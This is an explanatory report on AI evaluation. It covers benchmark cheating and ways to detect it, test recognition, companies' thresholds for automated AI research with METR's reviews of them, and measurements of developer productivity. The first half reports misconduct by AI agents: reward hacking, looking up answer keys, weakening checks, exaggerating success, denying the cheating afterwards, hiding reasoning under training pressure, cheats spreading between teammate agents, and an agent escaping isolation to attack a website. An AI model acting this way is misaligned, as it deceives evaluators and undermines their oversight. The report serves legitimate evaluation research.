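Evaluators usually start with the transcripts. METR uses models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. This is practical for about a thousand runs, but unflagged runs keep their scores.

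Failing to detect a trick in just a few runs can matter a great deal for the longest tasks. METR has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, with six runs each, for a total of 30 runs. An agent that used the same undetected trick in every run of one task would raise its success rate on these long tasks by up to 20 percentage points.

A careful audit can find much more cheating than earlier checks did. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on a security benchmark. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 37.1% of the passing runs involved it. Counting those runs as failures lowers the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%. Earlier checks of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful ones. Those checks covered different models, so some of the increase may come from more cheating rather than better detection.

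Some evaluators make cheating easier to detect by changing the tasks:

- **Impossible tasks.** Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. Any agent that passed must have cheated, and NIST notes that some leading models did so in a majority of cases. However, agents may cheat more when they are stuck, so the rate on ordinary tasks is probably lower.
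- **Planted loopholes.** Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, adds loopholes to Terminal-Bench tasks that a program can monitor. This avoids relying on people or models to judge transcripts, both of which can be unreliable. The program can't detect an agent that finds some other way to cheat.
- **Restricted access.** Scale AI found that models' scores dropped by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. This suggests that the models had been looking up answers, although they may also have used the site legitimately.

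Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment during a security benchmark and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the benchmark.

Reading a model's reasoning can help detect cheating, since models often write down what they intend to do. In one benchmark cited by Rogero, models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, so an evaluator who relied on the reasoning alone would miss the rest. The method could also stop working if developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, because the model can learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's reasoning in this way.

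Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is less reliable. Axios reports that the models in AISI's tests often failed to admit they had cheated, and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Telling agents not to cheat has had mixed results. In a 2025 METR experiment, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 70% when METR told it not to "reward hack" and 95% when METR told it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Kouremetis reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs by adding detailed rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, but four of the 22 models cheated more.

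### Do agents behave differently when they recognise a test?

There is good evidence that models sometimes recognise tests, and some evidence that this changes what they do. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned extensively about the test environment during METR's evaluation. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking. On BrowseComp, the test of finding information online, it then looked for the answer key instead of researching the question. Rogero reports that these attempts succeeded in two runs and failed in 16.

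In an experiment, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users wanted and what the scorer would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the scorer would reward, and increasingly so as training went on. A model like this might behave differently if it believed nobody was scoring its work, though the experiment used an older model and artificial beliefs.

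Seeing a teammate's cheat succeed can also make an agent more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any other work to see. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% of agents cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat.

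Many of OpenAI's researchers now use agents in teams. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A test of one agent working alone could therefore underestimate cheating by a team.

Models' ability to recognise tests also makes good results harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of runs in Gray Swan's tests, five months after METR found record levels of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have largely fixed the problem, Gray Swan's scenarios may give models less reason to cheat than METR's tasks do, or the newer model may be better at recognising tests of its honesty. METR warned in June that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

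Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training, but a model could still recognise that a situation is artificial. Records of real work are a useful check because they contain no test to recognise. Transluce, a research organisation, searched real coding sessions for signs that agents had exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the sessions involved flagrant or highly consequential cases.

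## What do AI companies test before releasing a model, and what do they conclude?

Before releasing a model, the leading AI companies assess how much of their own research it could take over. Their safety policies call for stronger safeguards once research automation reaches certain levels. Anthropic doesn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has reached the level in its policy. But on November 10, 2026, it said that it had reached that level as a company, because of what it expects from future models.

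Automatic tests can no longer settle this question because models now pass most of them. Anthropic instead relies on staff judgement, usage records and trends across many benchmarks. Outsiders can see little of this evidence.

### Why companies set thresholds for research

Most of the dangers in these policies are direct, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but the danger from research automation is less direct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that AI could speed up AI research so much that all the other dangers develop very quickly. By then, AI systems might also be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, so staff would have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence.

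OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate thresholds for speeding up research and automating it. The table uses Anthropic's policy from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Company and level | What would reach it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, by replacement | Models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost |
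| Anthropic, by acceleration | AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automated research |
| OpenAI, High | The effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
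| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Models have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years' worth would be an 81-fold gain, because yearly gains multiply. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. A company could therefore make its researchers twice as productive and still be well short of the threshold.

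OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

Anthropic's commitments are looser. At its threshold, it plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings. It lists stricter measures only as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. But it promises to delay development where necessary if it has a model that reaches the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition is hard to meet while several companies' models have similar scores.

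### Tests drawn from the companies' own work

Most of these tests work by ruling out a capability. For example, a model that can't speed up a small program as much as an expert could in a week isn't ready to replace that expert. A model that passes may still be unable to do the rest of the expert's job, so a test is most informative while models are failing it.

Anthropic, for example, tests how much an agent can speed up a kernel, a small program that does one type of calculation on the processors that train and run AI models. Anthropic considers a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved a 427-fold speedup, which would cut a five-minute calculation to 0.7 seconds.

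Opus 4.6 exceeded the 300 mark with a new scaffold that more than doubled its result in the standard one. Its speedup in the standard scaffold must therefore have been below 214. A company that tested only the standard scaffold would have concluded that the model fell well short of the mark.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes two tests of this type. In one, the agent receives OpenAI's code from before an employee's pull request and a description of the change, and hidden tests check its work. This is much like SWE-bench, but with private code.

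The other test consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model has to explain the cause of each problem using the code and the records of what went wrong. The memory crash in the fine-tuning example could have been one of these tasks if it had delayed a major project that long. To pass, a model would have to trace the crash to the overlong documents rather than blame the evaluation step. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High, but that conclusion does not cover OpenAI's much stronger models of autumn 2026.

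Google DeepMind has used a public test, METR's RE-Bench, in its assessments of Gemini models.

### When the tests become too easy

By February, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automatic tests of research ability, and Anthropic said it would probably stop reporting them. The company called its position a "gray zone" and expected that models could well soon cross the threshold it then used. By August, even Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated, according to a cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

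In June, the outside evaluator METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

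The August risk report also gives scores for how well Anthropic's models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for a model Anthropic kept for internal use and called Model 2.

These scores are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview, although METR found Mythos 5 generally better than an early version of Mythos Preview on difficult software tasks. Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on this test, but Mowshowitz puts its lead at 1.5 points, or about a month of progress, on an index that combines many benchmarks. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for research, in which case a general index would understate its importance for this threshold.

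The published conclusions about the autumn models are more informative than the scores. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Anthropic also judged that the model's effect on the pace of internal research was in line with the existing trend, and rated the risk from automated research as low.

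METR (2026) also examined Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR's strongest test evidence came from a limited-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

### Asking the staff

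In February, Anthropic based its case that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because its automatic tests were no longer useful. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

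The staff also described Opus 4.6's weaknesses. It had trouble managing its own work over a week when the task was ambiguous, and it didn't understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. It also missed simple solutions and struggled to change course when it received new information. These observations are probably more useful than the vote, because a later test could measure these weaknesses.

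METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The most serious problem with the report's survey of 16 people was that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance of automating an entry-level researcher's job in that time, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. A 40% chance would hardly show that the risk was very low.

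METR also objected to how Anthropic treated the answers. Five of the 16 initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But because Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers, it could correct probabilities that were too high but not ones that were too low.

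One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In the summary of its original review, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. The survey was described to staff as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and its most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted whether employees can judge such things accurately at all, partly because of its own earlier trials of how AI affects developers' productivity.

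Even with a better survey, Anthropic's argument would have ruled out only full automation. METR noted that AI could also speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction, for example if agents did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results. Anthropic's current policy covers this possibility through its acceleration route.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because it had tested the model itself and because, in the months since the model's release, nobody had credibly reported that it was automating an important field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

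METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking measures that might reveal acceleration earlier, such as research spending and the efficiency of algorithms.

### The August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its main products, and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low.

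The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on the private version of the report. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that describing the figure as "roughly two" would have been more informative than saying it was less than two.

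The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed that AI had been key to sustaining it since. If AI caused little of the acceleration, the threshold was not met. But Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of a substantial part of it, so uncertainty about the cause does not rule out that the threshold was met.

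Despite their disagreement, most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July 15. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to tell exactly how much.

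### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic changed its position in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. On November 2, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The Mythos 5.2 system card, dated one day before that second statement, says that Anthropic doesn't think the model has met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. The two documents may be consistent, because the card assesses one model while the prospectus covers where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy also allows the company to count a doubling that it expects but hasn't observed.

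A good reason to allow this is that benchmark scores reveal a faster trend only after the company has done the research that produced it. Anthropic admits in the prospectus that it has recognised a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. If it waited for clear evidence, the safeguards could arrive too late. But a forecast is harder to check than a test result, and Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't specified which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

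The effects of meeting the threshold are not yet clear, and Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications". Its policy guarantees a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. No current model has officially crossed the threshold, so a decision based on future models might not trigger that rule.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold. In February, it asked its staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The July policy sets the threshold at replacing the entire research staff, which is a much higher bar, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to it. The threshold appears easier to reach by the acceleration route. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it without seeming dangerous, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model hasn't technically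 crossed one. He argues that companies should honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, since the point of setting them in advance is to resist such reasoning.

### What outsiders can check

Fable 5.2 is public and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards, so anyone can test it on public benchmarks and compare the results with Anthropic's description. Outside researchers can't do this for an unreleased model like Model 2, and they can't read the transcripts from private tests.

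METR has had more access than the public, on varying terms. One of its reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is a fairly light review of another part of the August report, on misaligned AI. The September row in the table describes the terms METR (2026) reports for its evaluation of Mythos 5.1.

| What METR reviewed | What it could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
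|---|---|---|
| February report on automated research (review in May) | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups and other private material | Could redact or veto it, but did neither |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| August report on misalignment (October) | The internal report only | Could redact or veto it, but did neither |
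| August report on automated research (November) | The private report, unreleased models' benchmark scores, internal training metrics and interviews with staff | Could redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had |

METR needed the survey questions and Anthropic's answers about them to find that "none" included a missing answer and that the lowest option went up to 50%. It also needed the private August report to know how close "less than a factor of 2" was to two.

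The public still has to trust METR's summary. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with its November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could list the important types of evidence that were missing but couldn't show what they contained. It also didn't use the unreleased models during that assessment, and hadn't asked to.

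Reviews also take time. METR published its review of the August report 16 weeks after the report's cutoff date, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. METR's May review of the February report did not apply to Mythos Preview, which already existed. A careful review of earlier models is useful for judging a company's methods, but it can't inform the decision to release the next model.

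OpenAI has had less outside scrutiny in this area. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on GreaterWrong, points out that the GPT-5.5 system card named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. The post argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has reached a threshold, because OpenAI has a large commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI does sometimes announce unwelcome results. In 2026, it said it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is higher than the level it assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol.

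Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for keeping evidence private. Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. The safety and commercial reasons overlap, because a technique that speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor and could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

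Those reasons are weaker for some of the material. The wording of a staff survey reveals little about how to train a model, and publishing it would have let anyone notice the 50% option. Saturated tests no longer need to stay secret to keep future scores reliable, although some contain company code. Releasing a few would let outsiders look for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

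## Do agents make researchers and engineers faster?

Coding agents probably now make most researchers and engineers faster, but there is no reliable estimate of how much. In the first of two randomised trials by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The second trial, with newer tools, suggested a modest speedup, and METR thinks the true effect was larger. People's estimates of their own speedup are much higher, reaching about 12 times in Anthropic's recent internal polls.

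Researchers use the term "uplift" for the difference AI makes to a person's work. Some mean how much faster the person finishes a given task, and others mean how much more value the person produces.

### Why a capable agent may not save time

An agent writes the code, but someone has to instruct it, wait for it, check the result and fix any mistakes. Suppose a task would take a researcher an hour by hand. Instructing the agent and checking its work take 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 minutes, about a quarter less than working by hand. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the expected time is 62 minutes, slightly longer than working by hand.

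In a simple model, an agent saves time only if its success rate is higher than c/h, where c is the time spent instructing and checking it and h is the time the task takes by hand. If c is 20 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than one time in three on a one-hour task, and more than one time in nine on a three-hour task. It can therefore make sense to give agents long tasks that they usually fail. But long tasks generally take longer to check, and a mistake the researcher misses could waste far more time than the agent saved.

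People can avoid waiting by running several agents at once, but then they have more output to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention has become the bottleneck at the company. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees now spend some time building tools to keep track of the agents.

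### Speed and value

Suppose a researcher without an agent spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 hours on everything else. An agent makes the coding twice as fast, so the same work now takes 30 hours. The researcher uses the other ten hours to build an interactive dashboard with the agent. The dashboard would have taken 100 hours by hand, but it is only as valuable to the project as 20 hours of the researcher's work without an agent.

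| What to measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 40 hours before, 30 hours now | 1.3 times |
| Value of the week's work | Worth 60 hours of old work, done in 40 | 1.5 times |
| Speed on the new tasks | 140 hours by hand, 40 hours now | 3.5 times |

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) analyse these three quantities mathematically and find that the uplift in value lies between the other two if people divide their time sensibly. The dashboard is what Cunningham and Whitfill call a "Cadillac task", one where the time saved greatly overstates the value gained. Such tasks seem to be common. In Anthropic's 2025 workplace study, staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

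A large saving on some tasks can also mean a small gain overall. In an example from METR (2026), Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, which makes the person five times as fast. If such tasks make up about 11% of all work, the gain in output is 0.11 × ln 5, or 17% to 18%, by a standard approximation in economics. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the tasks people bring to Claude may not be typical of similar tasks.

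### METR's 2025 trial

In early trials, researchers set a task for people to do. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a person types, needed 56% less time. Most real programming is quite different, and a model's training data will contain many simple web servers. Other studies have counted the lines of code or pull requests that people produced in their normal jobs. AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code.

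Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. From February to June 2025, they ran a trial with 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience with them.

1. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
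2. The equivalent of a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.
3. The developer did the work, usually recording their screen, and made any changes that the project's reviewers asked for.
4. The developer reported the total time, and METR compared the two groups of tasks, adjusting for their forecast difficulty.

The developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, so they could not take on easier tasks or more of them when allowed to use AI. They could choose their tools and mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also work without AI if they didn't expect it to help, so the trial measured the effect of having access to it.

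The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) |

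The developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, even after months of using it in the trial. Their forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly accurate, but a person who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which could easily make the time seem shorter. For those developers, AI might be worth using even if it was slower.

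### Why the developers were slower

The screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they could use AI. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Waiting took only about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9%.

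Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it on tasks where it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, with over a million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.
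- The AI didn't know the projects' unwritten rules and history.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately. Becker and colleagues did find evidence against some obvious objections. The developers mostly used the best models of the time. Those who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

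The result applies to experienced people working on projects they know well, with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say AI could still give a substantial speedup on a small new project or in unfamiliar code. Researchers often do this kind of work. In the fine-tuning example, the researcher might know the training script well but have never written a tool to split documents, and an agent would probably save more time on the tool.

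The models are also very old now, but the trial is still a useful warning about self-reports because it compared people's beliefs about their work with a measurement of it.

### Why the follow-up was hard to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The others came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

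Both intervals include zero, so these results alone are consistent with AI having no effect. However, METR thinks they are probably too low, because the developers had come to depend on agents:

- More developers refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
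- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks.

One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Such selection can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three, for an overall saving of about 25%. If the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

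METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that the trial provided only very weak evidence of how much more.

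A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the selection mattered. Across all the developers, the average speedup was 6%. Under assumptions chosen to allow for the missing tasks and people, it was about 20%. The reanalysis deliberately used assumptions that favoured a high speedup, so the 20% isn't a best guess. Nor is it an upper limit, because the tasks that developers never submitted could have benefited far more than any in the data.

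METR has considered paying people more for shorter experiments, and assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI. Neither fully solves the problem, because the people who benefit most from AI would still be the least willing to work without it. METR's later pilot study avoided this problem by comparing two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI.

### What people report about themselves

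Surveys are cheap and don't require anyone to stop using AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

The three value questions were roughly as follows:

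- How many months would it have taken you to do equally valuable work without AI?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

Respondents were asked how long a month's work would have taken them without AI, and how much value they would have produced in that month without it. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "about half" to the second. The answers were less consistent than they should have been, probably because respondents found it hard to imagine working without AI. Another problem with the speed question is that respondents may count every new task that AI made possible.

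In METR's example, a person spends 10% of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at the usual speed for the rest. They do the week's work 3.9 times as fast as usual (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website is worth very little.

The respondents may also be unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR found many of the other respondents through its own contacts. METR looked closely at seven people who answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. For two of them, it could see public results of their work, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious.

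### Anthropic's polls and OpenAI's trade

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains, and the figures have risen quickly. A forum post by Wunan quotes an earlier system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. A mean that far above the median usually comes from a few very high answers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that the median was fourfold in March 2026. METR's October assessment covers newer polls, in which staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model.

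The March figure already drew scepticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a gain that large would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. It calls for more credible measurements inside the companies and describes these as hard but doable.

A 12-fold gain in speed is much easier to reach than a 12-fold gain in value, which would mean doing a year's worth of work every month. By the arithmetic of the website example, a person who spent 38% of the week on tasks that would have taken 30 times as long by hand could truthfully report being 12 times as fast, even if those tasks added little to their research. Anthropic's staff may not have answered this way, but the possibility is a good reason not to read the 12 as a measure of research output.

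The wording of the question matters more than the sample size. METR notes that Anthropic's polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while its poll for Claude Mythos Preview had about 130. A larger poll reduces the effect of a few extreme answers, but it can't correct a mistake that most respondents share, like the one developers made in the 2025 trial. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased about the gains than the employees.

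In its survey, OpenAI instead asked people what they would give up for agents. The median answer, according to The Rundown AI, was 40% of their team's headcount. This means six people with agents would be about as useful as ten without them, an uplift of 10/6, or roughly 1.7 times.

That calculation assumes that the team would otherwise have no agents. If it could still use older ones, the 1.7 would measure only how much the newest agents add to those. The respondents may also have imagined losing their least productive colleagues, or putting off some work, such as training new staff, for three months. Even so, 1.7 is close to the answers to METR's value questions and far below 12. People seem to give lower estimates when they have to weigh AI against something they value.

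METR asked a similar question about salaries, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's pay to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit of an employee's extra work. The answers also varied enormously, with some people offering more than their entire estimated pay.

### Estimating the time saved from transcripts

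Researchers can also estimate uplift without a control group from transcripts of agents' work. METR (2026) studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. METR's published code, the *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline*, estimates how much time each person actively spent guiding the agent, allowing for overlapping sessions. A model estimates how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI. The time savings factor is the second estimate divided by the first. If a person spent ten minutes guiding an agent through work that would have taken two hours without AI, the factor would be 12.

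The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR regards them as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. The method covers only work done with Claude Code, so it leaves out meetings, reading and other work done without it. Someone who becomes 13 times as fast at tasks that used to take a fifth of their week will finish the same week's work only about 1.2 times as fast.

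The comparison also assumes that someone would have done all the same work by hand. Epoch AI, which used a similar method to study the engineers who build Codex, notes that without AI these engineers would have built less or built things differently. The model's time estimates add more uncertainty, and Epoch AI uses the median of several estimates to reduce the noise.

### Does more code mean more research?

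Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa used this to estimate researchers' uplift without relying on their opinions. Suppose a researcher's output depends on both code and other work, such as planning and analysis. In the simplest model, uplift is:

U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. If β is one half, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8 times. This assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2 times.

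The estimate hardly changes if code is somewhat easier or harder to substitute for other work. It would not hold if every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Researchers who spent half their time coding could then at most double their output, even if coding took no time, because the other half of their work would take as long as before. An eightfold increase in code would be impossible unless much of the code was surplus.

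Some of the code written with agents may have little value. Kwa says that people at METR generate a lot of barely useful code, such as a tool that draws the connections between a project's tasks. Agents may also write more lines to do the same thing. Ten developers in the 2025 trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about two.

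Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The model assumes researchers divide their time in the way that best advances their research. The 2025 trial casts doubt on this because the developers kept using tools that slowed them down. Kwa also suggests that people may write more code because it has become more fun.

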